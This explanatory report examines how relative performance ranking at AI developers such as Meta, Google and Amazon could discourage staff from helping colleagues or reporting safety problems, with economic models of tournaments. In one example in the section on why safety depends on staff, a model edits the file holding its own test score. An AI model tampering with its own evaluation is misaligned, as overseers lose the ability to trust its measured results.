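# How relative performance ranking inside AI labs could affect safety reporting and cooperation

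## What relative ranking is and why it might matter for AI safety

Relative ranking means judging employees against one another instead of against a fixed standard. Employers use the rankings to divide bonuses and to decide whom to promote and sometimes whom to dismiss. The practice spread through large American companies in the 1980s and 1990s, and critics have long blamed it for setting colleagues against each other. Some companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems now rate staff this way. This might matter for AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, if ranking makes the people who build and test these systems less willing to share information, help other teams, report problems or disagree with their managers.

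### One team, rated two ways

Suppose ten engineers test AI models before their company releases them, and at the end of the year their manager scores each person's work out of 100. The company could apply its written standard, under which 60 points meets expectations and 85 exceeds them, or it could require every manager to put 20 percent of staff at the top, 70 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the bottom.

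| Engineer | Score | Rating against the fixed standard | Rating under the 20/70/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 94 | Exceeds | Top |
| Ben | 91 | Exceeds | Top |
| Chloe | 88 | Exceeds | Middle |
| Six others | 70 to 80 | Meets | Middle |
| Jon | 68 | Meets | Bottom |

Chloe and Jon did the same work in both columns. Under the split, Chloe loses the top rating because only two people can have it, and Jon gets the bottom rating because one person must. If all ten scored five points more next year, the engineer who had 80 points would now exceed expectations against the fixed standard, but the split would still put two people at the top and one at the bottom. Chloe's rating against the standard depends only on Chloe's own score, but under the split it also depends on the other nine scores, so it would go up if Ben had a bad year.

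In The Work Forward's *Stop Ranking People, Start Lifting Performance*, a former Microsoft employee says that everyone on a team of ten knew from the first day that two people would get a great review, seven a mediocre one and one a terrible one.

### The forms of ranking

The split in the table is a forced distribution, or stack ranking, in which fixed shares of staff must receive the top and bottom ratings. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for the federal civil service, uses "forced distribution" more loosely, for any system that assigns ratings within preset limits on all or part of the scale. Microsoft's old curve had five grades, supposedly with shares of 20, 20, 40, 13 and 7 percent, according to Orosz (2025), in *Is Big Tech becoming more cutthroat?*. OPM's new rules for most federal employees cap only the high ratings and set no quota for the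 lowest. In an example from OPM's *Questions and Answers on 5 CFR part 430, subpart B Final Regulations*, an agency has 983 employees and a 30 percent cap. Thirty percent of 983 is 294.9, so at most 294 people may receive one of the two highest ratings. On the invented team, a 20 percent cap at the top would still deny Chloe the higher rating, but Jon would keep "meets".

Fixed percentages work poorly in small groups. A former Metropolitan Life employee complained to Meisler (2003), in *Dead Man's Curve*, that ten percent of a group of 25 is two and a half people. Even supporters of ranking want a minimum group size. Helen Handfield-Jones, a former McKinsey consultant, put it at 23 or 25 employees, and Dick Grote, a consultant who installs ranking systems, preferred at least 37. Edward Lawler, a management scholar at the University of Southern California, argued in strategy+business' *The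 Folly of Forced Ranking* that a bell curve appears reliably only in groups of thousands whose makeup is left to chance, whereas companies select and train their staff. McEntire (2025), in *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, simulated ranking within teams, with fixed shares promoted and dismissed, and found systematic errors in where employees were placed, no matter how well managers carried out the ranking. This result comes from a model of a company, but it is consistent with the table, where nothing about Jon's work explains his bottom rating.

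Under an expected distribution, the percentages are targets that managers are allowed to miss. Chloe's manager could submit three top ratings and none at the bottom, but would then have to defend them. Goldman Sachs reportedly aims for roughly 25 percent of staff exceeding expectations, 65 percent fully meeting them and 10 percent partially meeting them (Lean Blog, 2026). How far such a target differs from a quota depends on what happens to a manager who misses it. In a talk, *The Performance Curve*, Karp (2025) imagined the reply to a manager whose whole team had met expectations: "These reviews don't align well with the performance curve." A manager who gets that reply every year may well start submitting the expected two top ratings, seven middle ratings and one bottom rating.

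Calibration is a meeting in which managers compare their staff and adjust ratings relative to one another. It doesn't require a curve. If another manager gives "exceeds" for work that Chloe's manager would score at 75, the two managers can agree on a common standard without disadvantaging Chloe. Lawler recommended calibration because a manager whose staff were all outstanding could rate them that way and defend the ratings to other managers.

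Calibration becomes a form of ranking, though, when a quota caps the ratings. Under the procedure in OPM's *Changes to Performance Management*, the employee writes a self-assessment, and the supervisor gives a preliminary rating against the standard, ignoring the cap. The supervisor then ranks the staff from highest to lowest performer. A panel of senior employees reviews the preliminary ratings and the rankings, and assigns final ratings that fit the cap.

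Calibration also tends to widen the comparison pool, the group of employees whom managers rank against one another. In a pool of several hundred, Chloe competes less with Ana and Ben than with people in other departments. OPM assures federal staff that they "will not compete within their teams", because the caps apply to larger units. Heckman (2026), in *‘A rushed and complicated system.’ Federal employees say they're in the dark*, nonetheless reported in October that the caps risked pitting teammates against each other. A large pool weakens the rivalry between any two people, but the supervisor still has to rank Ana, Ben and Chloe before the panel meets.

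Promotion often works as a tournament, where prizes depend on the order of finish rather than on how much each person produced. If Ana scores 94 points and Ben scores 91 in a competition for one senior post, Ana gets the post and Ben gets nothing. Ana would also have won with 92. Under a fixed standard, everyone whose work reaches the senior level is promoted, so both Ana and Ben might move up.

The harshest form of relative ranking dismisses the lowest-rated employees every year. General Electric's *2000 Annual Report* (2001) says that a company must remove its bottom 10 percent "and keep removing it every year", and calls it "false kindness" to let weak performers settle into a career that a later manager would end. Under this rule, Jon loses the job despite being eight points above the standard, and someone else on the team loses theirs the next year. Under the fixed standard, nobody on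 the team would be dismissed. Even Grote, an advocate of forced ranking, told Meisler that it loses its effectiveness after about three rounds, once the clear underperformers have left.

Employers accept these oddities because managers, left to themselves, tend to rate nearly everyone well. OPM gave rating inflation as a main reason for its new rules. Some evidence also suggests that forced grades make people work harder. In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, an experiment in which supervisors' grades set workers' bonuses, productivity was about 6 to 12 percent higher when supervisors had to give differentiated grades than when they could grade freely. The gain was less clear among participants who had already worked under free grading, and in one variant forced grades did harm. An employer can also lose someone by withholding a high rating. In *Cut to the Curve*,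 Bond's (2026) study of forced ranking at a multinational firm, a finance executive recalls an employee who protested in mid-February, "I've never been solid at anything in my whole life", and left on April 28.

### From General Electric to the technology companies

The Sandia Corporation used forced distribution before General Electric made it famous, and lost a 1975 age discrimination suit over the system in which Lawler testified as an expert. According to Olson (2013), GE popularized the method under Jack Welch, its chief executive from 1981 to 2001, and Microsoft, Ford and Conoco copied it. Estimates of its spread differ. Meisler reported figures of up to one in five Fortune 500 companies in 2003, while Korn Ferry's *Are ‘Rank and Yank’ Performance Reviews Making a Comeback?* repeats an estimate of 42 percent of large US companies in the 2000s. Ford dropped its system after discrimination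 suits that it settled for $10.5 million in 2002. GE gave up formal forced ranking around 2005 and began to abandon annual reviews ten years later, according to Government Executive's *GE Had to Kill Its Annual Performance Reviews* (2015). In a survey behind i4cp's *Four Major Flaws of Force Ranking* (2012), the share of companies using forced rating or ranking fell from 49 percent in 2009 to 14 percent in 2011. Microsoft ended its system in November 2013, when its head of human resources told staff "No more curve" in an email that appears in SHRM's *‘Stack Ranking’ Ends at Microsoft, Generating Heated Debate*. Technology companies have since returned to similar systems. Amazon sorts employees into five tiers with a fixed percentage for each, according to *Amazon has a new performance review system* (Lutz, 2025). In 2025, Meta raised the share of staff whom managers of large teams should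 rate below expectations, according to Lean Blog. Fortune (2026) connected Meta's newest review system with a wider wish among technology executives to reward output. The US government ended its own ban on forced distribution on August 6, 2026, through rules that Kupor (2026) announced as OPM's director in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*.

### Why AI safety depends on what employees do

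AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, learn from their staff when a model is dangerous. For example, an engineer might run a test and find that the model gave instructions it should have refused to give, or a researcher reading logs might notice that the model edited the file holding its own test score. An executive decides whether to release the model, perhaps weeks later, based on a summary that several people have written and shortened.

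For the warning to reach that executive, somebody has to speak up, which here means telling a person with power to act about a problem, an error or a disagreement. An employee might do this in conversation or by filing an incident report, a record of a harmful or nearly harmful event that others can act on or learn from. Automatic checks catch some problems, but people have to build the checks, read the results and decide whether an odd result deserves attention.

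AI safety depends on staff helping each other as well as reporting problems. When an AI model produces an odd result, it is often unclear whether the model is dangerous or the test is broken, and the engineer who saw the result may need an afternoon of a colleague's time or another team's tool to find out. If colleagues are reluctant to spend time helping, the question may stay unresolved until after the model is released. Regulators and outside auditors can only partly correct for this, because much of what they examine is what staff chose to write down.

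### The argument in four premises

The worry about ranking joins this dependence on staff to the incentives of the ten engineers. In full it runs:

1. AI developers rank their staff relatively.
2. Relative ranking reduces helping and sharing among colleagues.
3. Ranking discourages people from reporting safety problems in the same way as it discourages helping.
4. The effect is large enough to matter beside the other pressures on staff.

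The argument works only if all four hold. If only the first two do, for example, AI developers may have a teamwork problem but not a safety problem.

The best test of premise 1 would be internal documents, such as rating guidelines, instructions to managers, and the tables that turn ratings into bonuses. They would have to cover the people who build and test models, since a quota for sales staff is little evidence of one for researchers. The next best evidence would be matching accounts from current and former employees. Public statements are weaker evidence. Microsoft told Meisler in 2003, "We don't use forced ranking", yet Orosz dates the company's curve from the 1990s to 2013 and reports that its chief executive first acknowledged the system to staff in 2011. Government Executive described "shadow rankings" that continue informally after a company announces the end of rankings. Managers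 may therefore apply percentages in the calibration meeting even when the written policy contains none.

Management writers often treat premise 2 as obvious. A consultant at Korn Ferry asks, "Why would I go out of my way to help my colleague succeed?", and Lawler wrote that people under such systems are much less likely to train each other or share information. These are predictions from incentives. Testing them requires an experiment that changes only the rating rule and measures how much people help, or company records from before and after a change of system. The test also has to separate the effect of ranking from that of individual credit, which is reward for a person's own measured output. An engineer who earns a bonus for each completed test loses money by helping a colleague even without ranking, because the time comes out of the engineer's own work. Under ranking, the colleague's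 improvement can also lower the helper's rank.

Premise 3 extends the argument from productivity to safety, and experiments on helping alone cannot establish it. Suppose Jon finds a mistake in one of Ana's tests that makes a model look safer than it is. Telling Ana privately takes time and improves a rival's work, much as helping does. Telling the manager may lower Ana's standing, so ranking could even encourage Jon to do it. If the mistake is Jon's own, admitting it gives nine other people an advantage. If the manager made it, Jon would have to correct the person who sets Jon's rating. The evidence therefore has to measure how many errors people disclose under different reward rules, either in workplaces that record this or in experiments where admitting a mistake lowers a participant's rank.

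Premise 4 concerns how much ranking contributes to silence compared with other causes. Employees of an AI developer might also keep quiet because they signed a confidentiality agreement, own shares whose value depends on the next release, fear retaliation (a penalty for raising a concern, which can include a lowered rating), or believe in the project and think the risk is small. Surveys that ask staff why they stayed silent would help to weigh ranking against these reasons. It would be even better to compare reporting at similar developers with and without ranking, or at one developer before and after it changed its system, provided that little else changed at the same time.

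## How AI developers rate their staff

Meta, Google and Amazon, which all build AI models, rate staff relative to one another. Anthropic and OpenAI hold regular reviews, but it is unclear from public evidence whether their managers must fit ratings to a distribution. Nearly all the evidence on Meta and Google covers the whole company, and the researchers who train and test models are a small minority of the staff.

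Much of this evidence comes from memos that employees leaked to journalists. These memos are good evidence of what a company told its managers to do, but weaker evidence of what the managers did. Press reports based on unnamed employees are less reliable, and job adverts are the least informative because companies write them to attract applicants. The mathematical paper *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) claims in passing that Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened relative ranking since 2022, and the memos broadly support this.

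### Meta

In January 2025, Meta told its staff that it would dismiss about 5 percent of them for poor performance and hire replacements. Meta had about 72,000 employees, so the cut would affect roughly 3,600 people, according to Fortune's *Meta to cut roughly 5% of staff, targeting lowest performers* (2025). The company announced this number about four weeks before it told the people concerned, whereas under a fixed standard the number would have depended on how many people fell short.

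Some of those who lost their jobs disputed that they were low performers. *Mark Zuckerberg warned employees to prepare for an ‘intense year’* (Lake, 2025) quoted a content manager who had received "exceeds expectations" at her midyear review. Several others told Business Insider that their 2024 assessments were at or above expectations. Managers may have run out of people with poor ratings before they reached the required number. The midyear rating might also have been out of date by February, though that wouldn't explain the dismissal of people with good assessments for the full year. Neither explanation is certain, because Meta didn't tell Fortune what it counted as low performance and the accounts come from people who had just been dismissed.

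In 2025, Meta asked managers of teams of 150 or more people to place 15 to 20 percent of staff in the lowest tier, according to Lean Blog. In a department of 200, that means 30 to 40 people. This is an expected distribution, because the range leaves managers some choice, but a manager who found only five weak performers in that department would be far outside it. Smaller teams have no target of their own, but the target can still affect them, because the head of the department has to get 30 or 40 names from their managers.

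In 2026, Meta replaced its review system with Checkpoint, which has four ratings and two review cycles a year. Business Insider obtained a memo about the change. The table uses the staff shares and bonus multipliers in Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026). *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the change, but the spokesperson did not mention these percentages. The last two columns show an invented department of 200 people, each of whom would receive a half-yearly bonus of $20,000 at a multiplier of 100 percent.

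| Rating | Expected share | Multiplier | People out of 200 | Half-yearly bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, with the Meta Award | A small number | 300% | Unknown | $60,000 |
| Outstanding | About 20% | 200% | 40 | $40,000 |
| Excellent | About 70% | 115% | 140 | $23,000 |
| Needs improvement | About 7% | 50% | 14 | $10,000 |
| Not meeting expectations | About 3% | 0% | 6 | $0 |

At Meta, an engineer who drops from "outstanding" to "excellent" loses $17,000 in half a year. The next step down costs another $13,000, and the last another $10,000. An engineer rated "excellent" instead of "outstanding" in both of the year's cycles loses $34,000 plus some company shares, because Meta bases its annual share grant on the average of the two ratings. A manager could use ratings to punish an engineer for raising a warning, and a former head of security at WhatsApp alleges in a lawsuit that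 managers at Meta retaliated this way.

The shares are almost the same as on the hypothetical team of ten engineers. If Meta applied them to that team, Chloe would earn $23,000 for her 88 points instead of $40,000, because Ana and Ben scored slightly more.

Meta hasn't disclosed how strictly it enforces the shares. Angelo called them a "predicted distribution", which suggests that managers can miss them. But Meta has a financial reason to enforce them. If the department head rated 60 people "outstanding" instead of 40, by moving 20 up from "excellent", the bonuses would cost another $340,000 every half-year, and somebody at Meta would probably question the increase.

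Checkpoint seems less harsh on low-rated staff than the 2025 instruction, though the comparison is rough because the rating scales differ. About 10 percent of staff are expected to fall in Checkpoint's two lowest ratings, compared with 15 to 20 percent in a single low rating under the 2025 instruction. Checkpoint also increased bonuses for high ratings. Staff might therefore fear dismissal less and compete more for those ratings.

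The memo also contained a complaint about peer feedback, the comments employees write about each other's work. Staff spent 330,000 hours on it each cycle, and fewer than a quarter of managers found it helpful, according to Mediaweek. Meta presented Checkpoint as a way to save time. If it does so by reducing peer feedback, managers will hear less about who helped whom, unless they ask in some other way.

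Meta hasn't published the ratings from Checkpoint's first cycle, due in mid-2026, so it is unclear whether managers kept to the expected shares. A lawsuit gives some idea of how the company may have used rankings just before then. Twenty-six employees selected for layoffs sued Meta in July, after it had decided to cut about 8,000 jobs. They allege that Meta chose people with the help of "algorithmically assisted performance ranking and calibration" and records of their keystrokes and AI use, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). The court refused to halt the layoffs but left open a preliminary injunction if the employees could present evidence on how Meta had chosen people, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. The layoffs took effect on May 20, so any ratings behind them probably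 came from the older system.

Checkpoint probably covers Meta's AI researchers. Meta planned to explain it at an all-staff meeting, and neither Mediaweek nor Angelo mentions an exemption. The older system seems to have applied to researchers too, since one who left in 2025 complained about performance reviews in a parting essay. But Meta could use the same four ratings everywhere and still allow its AI groups a larger share of top ratings. It could also pay its most sought-after researchers so much in shares that a bonus of this size hardly matters to them.

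### Google

In 2022 Google asked managers to put 6 percent of employees, or roughly 10,000 people, in a low category, according to people who described the system to The Information. Under the previous system, managers had been expected to put 2 percent there. *Google, Meta, Salesforce, and more get tough on employee evaluations* (McGlauflin, 2023) reported that Google also reduced the share in the top two ratings from 27 to 22 percent. In a department of 200, these changes would put 12 people in the low category instead of 4, and 44 in the top two ratings instead of 54. A low rating put an employee at risk of corrective action, and managers could use it to withhold bonuses and shares.

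In April 2025, Google's head of compensation, John Casey, emailed staff about changes for 2026. Google's five ratings, from lowest to highest, are "not enough impact", "moderate", "significant", "outstanding" and "transformative". Casey promised to raise the "ratings distribution guidance" that leaders receive for "outstanding", according to the email quoted in HR Grapevine's *Google boosts comp for top performers* (2025). Google was therefore telling staff that leaders receive expected shares of staff for ratings, though the word "guidance" suggests that leaders may depart from them.

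The change partly reversed the tightening of 2022, because more people could now receive a high rating. Google funded the larger rewards at the top by slightly reducing the bonus and share multipliers for "significant" and "moderate", which kept the total cost the same. Casey assured staff that "significant", the rating most of them get, would still bring an above-target bonus. But an employee at Google can still lose money when more colleagues do outstanding work, even if the employee's own rating doesn't change.

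It is unclear whether Google managers still have to place 6 percent of employees in the low category. According to HR Grapevine, Casey's email covered compensation and the upper ratings. The trade publication HRKatha reported that Google was putting more emphasis on relative performance, but gave no new figure for the low category.

The larger gap concerns Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models and which neither McGlauflin nor HR Grapevine mentions. The 6 percent target applied to full-time employees, which may well include DeepMind's, but a company-wide target doesn't show what any one research group does. DeepMind could meet it in full, or most of the low ratings could come from other departments.

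### Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

Amazon, which trains its own AI models, has the most rigid system in this group if Lutz is right that it uses a forced distribution. McGlauflin reported from leaked documents that Amazon also tries to lose about 6 percent of its office staff each year through "unregretted attrition", its term for departures it doesn't mind. Low-scoring employees enter coaching programs called Focus and Pivot. Amazon expected more than a third of the people on performance improvement plans to fail, although it denied that the plans were a punishment.

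A target for departures can put more pressure on a team than a target for low ratings, because a manager can give someone a low rating and still keep them. With a target for departures, somebody has to leave, and if nobody is performing badly, the manager has to choose among people who are doing their jobs.

Amazon also asks its office staff to list three to five accomplishments that show their best work, according to Angelo. Staff could include help they gave another team. But an engineer who spent an afternoon working out why a colleague's test gave an odd result would probably leave that off such a short list, particularly if the test turned out to be fine.

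The evidence for Microsoft is much weaker. HRKatha reported that Microsoft and Google now both give relative performance more weight in reviews, but it didn't give the share of staff at each rating. The report therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft has brought back the rating curve it dropped in 2013.

At xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, the pressure on staff has come from outside the review system. Executives from Tesla and SpaceX, two other companies run by Elon Musk, reportedly audited xAI's teams in early 2026 to find underperformers, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. xAI had merged with SpaceX a few weeks earlier and was already losing senior engineers. No report gives a quota for underperformers, so the auditors could have judged everyone against a fixed standard. The audit is therefore evidence of harsh evaluation, but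 not of relative ranking. An audit like this may frighten people as much as a forced distribution does, which could discourage them from admitting mistakes even without ranking.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

The public evidence on how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates its staff consists mainly of job adverts. In 2025, the company advertised for a Performance Programs Lead to build performance systems "from the ground up" and balance rigorous evaluation with a collaborative culture. By 2026, it was advertising for a Performance and Talent Program Manager to run promotions, two review cycles a year and shorter "performance pulses", and to improve its "calibration" and "rating constructs".

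These words show that Anthropic's managers rate staff and compare the ratings, but not that the ratings must follow a curve, since calibration doesn't require one. The adverts don't mention expected shares for each rating, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because a company is unlikely to tell applicants about a quota for low ratings. Anthropic also describes its researchers as a "single cohesive team" working on a few large projects. They may work that way, but the description doesn't show how Anthropic divides pay and promotion among them.

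OpenAI's job adverts offer slightly stronger hints of relative ranking. The company pays performance-related bonuses to eligible employees, according to its advert for a *Senior Talent & Succession Program Manager* (2026). The manager would design talent reviews, which are meetings about whom to promote or prepare for important posts, and "drive differentiation" by helping leaders identify "top, critical, and developing talent". Differentiation means treating stronger and weaker performers differently, which a company can do with or without fixing the share of staff who get each rating. The post also belonged to a different part of the personnel department from performance and rewards, so OpenAI might rank people when it plans successions and still set bonuses against a fixed standard, or the reverse.

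Economic theory gives a weak reason to expect less ranking at AI developers. Yildirim modelled an employer whose staff work hard mainly to build a reputation for talent. If each person's output is a good guide to their talent, the employer does best with confidential ratings that compare people with their colleagues. If output is a noisy guide, the employer does better with ratings that give people credit for their colleagues' success. Output seems to be a noisy guide in AI research, because the result of an experiment depends on luck, computing power and other people's code. But Meta and Google employ AI researchers, and both set company-wide expected shares of staff for each rating, so employers don't necessarily follow the model.

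One page of either company's instructions to managers would settle whether that company uses a distribution. Without that, the first premise remains unproved for two of the most important AI developers. The evidence also covers only American companies, not Chinese developers.

### Leaderboards for AI use

In 2026, some technology companies began to rank employees by how much AI they used. They usually measured this in tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, which OpenAI estimates are about four characters long. Heavy users often run agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and can use tokens all night.

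In November 2025, Meta told staff that reviews would cover their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). The company planned to reward exceptional results by teams as well as individuals. At an all-staff meeting in January, leaders tied ratings and bonuses to evidence of such results, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta links employee AI usage to performance reviews & rewards* (2026).

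A Meta employee then built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which listed the company's top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reported in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete to be...* that the leading user averaged 281 billion tokens in a 30-day period. That is more than a trillion characters, and it could have cost Meta over $1.4 million. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their counts. The employee closed the leaderboard two days after The Information revealed it, and Meta denied having asked for this. Meta also had an official dashboard for software engineers. OpenAI has a leaderboard too, and its heaviest user consumed 210 billion tokens in one week in March.

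In May, Amazon set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI tools every week, and ranked developers by the tokens they consumed. Some ran unnecessary tasks to raise their counts, and Amazon scrapped the scheme in less than a month, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). A developer could meet the weekly target with a single task, so the target alone doesn't explain why people ran so many. The leaderboard gave them a reason to do more than their colleagues. They may also have assumed that their managers read the counts, which would have been a reason to inflate them even without a ranking. In *The Pulse*, Orosz described developers at Microsoft, Salesforce and Meta who wasted tokens to reach levels of AI use that they treated as targets.

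Meta's leaders gave conflicting messages about whether token counts mattered. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. "Keep doing it," he said. "No limit." But in an April memo, he warned that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of using them. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, 龙's report for a Chinese financial news site, includes the warning and describes token counts as one of several hundred measures that Meta tracked in its performance system.

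In September Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts or dashboards of AI use to evaluate them. It also removed "usage of AI" from its review criteria, according to Pearl's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (2026), which cites WIRED and The Information. A Meta spokesperson called this a clarification and said the company had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews. Some employees disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (2026). If the spokesperson is right, employees spent large sums of Meta's money to improve a number that had no effect on their ratings. Employees may respond to what they think their managers count, even if the written rules say otherwise.

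The leaderboards are weak evidence that ranking makes people less helpful, because running a pointless agent wastes money and computing power but doesn't require anyone to refuse a colleague's request. The habit of working for visible results also predates the leaderboards. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) repeats a passage from 2022, in which Orosz observed that Meta's emphasis on individual impact led some people to pursue short-term, measurable successes and to assume that teamwork might bring less reward. Meta would still have this problem of individual credit if it abolished its expected shares. The September memo told managers to consider the quality of an engineer's output, the speed of the work, and the complexity and scope of the problems. An engineer who helps another team find a fault in its test may score poorly on all of these, unless the manager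 counts the other team's result as the engineer's output too.

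## How rank-based reward changes the cost of helping a colleague

Under relative ranking, an engineer who repairs a colleague's test also strengthens a rival. Economists have modelled the resulting disadvantage to the helper since the 1980s. Its size depends mainly on how many people are ranked together and how many of them the help reaches.

### A contest between two engineers

The basic model comes from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). Two workers compete, and each one's output is the sum of effort and luck. The employer sees the output but cannot tell how much of it was luck. The worker with the higher output receives a winner's prize, W1, and the other receives a loser's prize, W2, however narrow the margin. Lazear and Rosen modeled a whole career, in which workers invest in skill when young, but the same reasoning applies to effort over a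 year.

Suppose that Ana and Ben, the two strongest of the ten engineers, compete for a senior post that pays the winner $50,000 more than the loser. Ana chooses the effort, a, that gives the largest value of

W2 + P × (W1 − W2) − C(a)

where P is Ana's chance of winning and C(a) is what the effort costs Ana in tiredness and lost free time. Let m be the amount by which one more unit of output raises P when Ana and Ben are level. Ana keeps adding effort until another unit costs as much as it gains, which happens when

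C′(a) = m × (W1 − W2)

where C′(a) is the cost of one more unit.

If m is 2 percentage points, another unit of effort gains Ana 2 percent of $50,000, or $1,000. Suppose each unit is more tiring than the last, so that the fifth costs her $500, the tenth $1,000 and the twentieth $2,000. Ana then stops at ten units. If the employer doubled the prize gap to $100,000, another unit would gain her $2,000 and she would work twenty units. Paying both the winner and the loser $10,000 more would change nothing, because only the gap appears in the equation. Ben makes the same calculation, so both work harder and each still has an even chance of winning.

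An employer could get the same effort by paying for each unit of output, or by giving a bonus to everyone who reaches a fixed standard. Lazear and Rosen showed that all three schemes can work equally well when workers don't mind risk. Ranking has an advantage when it is easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person did. It also cancels out luck that workers share. If a computing failure reduces Ana's and Ben's output by three units each, both may miss a fixed standard, but their order stays the same. But ranking makes Ana's reward depend on Ben's individual luck as well as Ana's own.

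The workers in this model choose only how hard to work. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) considers workers who can also affect each other's output. In a contest between two people, the prize depends only on who produces more, so reducing Ben's output by one unit is worth as much to Ana as producing another unit herself. The $50,000 gap that makes Ana work harder therefore also rewards her for sabotaging Ben and penalizes her for helping him. Raising Ben's output by one unit costs her $1,000 in expected prize money, the same amount she would gain by lowering it by one unit.

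Lazear's remedy was pay compression, or narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers. If the employer halved the gap to $25,000, helping Ben would cost Ana only $500. But producing another unit of her own output would also gain her only $500, so she would stop at five units of effort instead of ten. Lazear concluded that some compression is worthwhile when pay depends on comparisons between workers. The right amount depends on how much the employer needs them to cooperate.

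### Larger pools

Few companies rank people in pairs. In a larger pool, helping one rival hurts the helper's own chance of a reward less, because that rival is only one of many competitors.

Suppose that everyone in a pool of N people is equally likely to get each rating, and that one more unit of Ana's own output is worth $1,000 to Ana in expected bonus. If all N people produced one more unit, nobody's rank would change, and neither would Ana's expected bonus. The other N − 1 people's gains must therefore cost Ana $1,000 in total, exactly cancelling the gain from Ana's own unit. Since the rivals are alike, each one's extra unit costs Ana the same amount:

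cost of lifting one rival by one unit = $1,000 / (N − 1)

This comes to $250 in a pool of 5, $111 in a pool of 10 and about $7 in a pool of 150. The result holds for any prizes that depend only on rank, such as a single promotion or a forced distribution with five grades. The $1,000 is an assumed figure and may vary with the size of the pool, but it is plausible. On a half-yearly bonus of $20,000, the step from "excellent" to "outstanding" at Meta is worth $17,000, so one more unit would be worth about $1,000 if it raised the chance of the higher rating by six percentage points.

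The same ratio appears in a different model in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams?*, by Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues. In that model, a manager gives one bonus to the person who seems to have produced the most, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the team's output. When all n team members are equally productive, raising a colleague's output lowers a person's chance of winning by 1/(n − 1) of the amount that an equal increase in their own output would raise it.

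Sabotage also benefits the saboteur less in a large pool, if it hits only one person. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Someone who harms one rival bears all the effort and risk, while the other contestants share the benefit.

A larger pool doesn't lower the cost of help that reaches everyone, however. Suppose Ana writes a tool that adds one unit to the output of whoever uses it. If she keeps it private, she moves ahead of everyone else and gains $1,000. If she shares it with the whole pool, everyone's output rises equally, so the ranks stay the same and she doesn't gain the $1,000. Sharing costs her $1,000 whether the pool has 5 people or 150. A warning can cost just as much. If Ana discovers that a shared dataset is corrupted, telling everyone saves each rival a unit of wasted work and gives up her advantage.

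If Ana keeps the tool private, the company forgoes 4 units of output in a pool of 5, but 149 units in a pool of 150. In the larger pool, ranking does little to discourage an engineer from helping one rival, but it can discourage her from publishing something that would help all 149.

People may also compete in a smaller pool than the official one. If the head of a 150-person department met Meta's 2025 target by asking each manager of ten people for one or two names, an engineer would compete mainly with nine close colleagues, and improving one colleague's standing would cost the engineer about $111 instead of $7. Those nine are also the people most likely to ask the engineer for help.

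### The cost of lost time

All these figures leave out the time that helping takes, which is a cost under any form of individual credit, with or without ranking.

In the table's example, an afternoon of Ana's own work produces one unit, worth $1,000 to her under either scheme. She can instead spend the afternoon raising one colleague's output by one unit, or writing a tool that raises each colleague's output by one unit but is of no use to her.

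| Reward scheme | Who benefits | Cost of lost time | Cost of stronger rivals | Total cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual credit, no ranking | One colleague | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Ranking in a pool of 5 | One colleague | $1,000 | $250 | $1,250 |
| Ranking in a pool of 150 | One colleague | $1,000 | $7 | $1,007 |
| Individual credit, no ranking | Every colleague | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
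| Ranking in a pool of any size | Every colleague | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

In the pool of 150, lost time accounts for more than 99 percent of the cost of helping one colleague. Ana would have almost as much reason to refuse if the company abolished ranking and paid $1,000 a unit instead. Pay for individual output may therefore explain such refusals better than the ranking curve that critics blame.

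Drago and Garvey (1993), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, separated these effects in a model of two workers who compete for promotion and can help each other. The amount of help, h, that serves a worker best is

h = [p(s − 1 − Δ) − iΔ] / (1 − Δ²) + g / (1 + Δ)

Here p is the promotion prize, i is the individual credit a worker receives for each unit of output, and g is the worker's share in the pair's joint output. How much credit the helper gets is s, which ranges from 0, when all of it goes to the person helped, to 2, when all of it goes to the helper. Δ is how much helping interferes with the helper's own work, from 0 to 1.

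Individual credit appears in the formula only as iΔ, so it discourages helping only to the extent that helping gets in the way of other work. If Δ is zero, the formula becomes h = p(s − 1) + g, and the promotion prize still reduces helping as long as s is below 1.

The effect of ranking is therefore easiest to detect in requests that take almost no time, such as sending a file, answering a quick question or lending a tool. An engineer paid only for individual output has no financial reason to refuse these requests, but an engineer ranked in a small comparison pool does. If staff refuse only requests that would take them an afternoon, pay for individual output is enough to explain the refusals.

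### Shares in the company and team bonuses

The last term in Drago and Garvey's formula raises the amount of help. A worker who owns part of the joint output, for example through company shares, gains when a colleague produces more.

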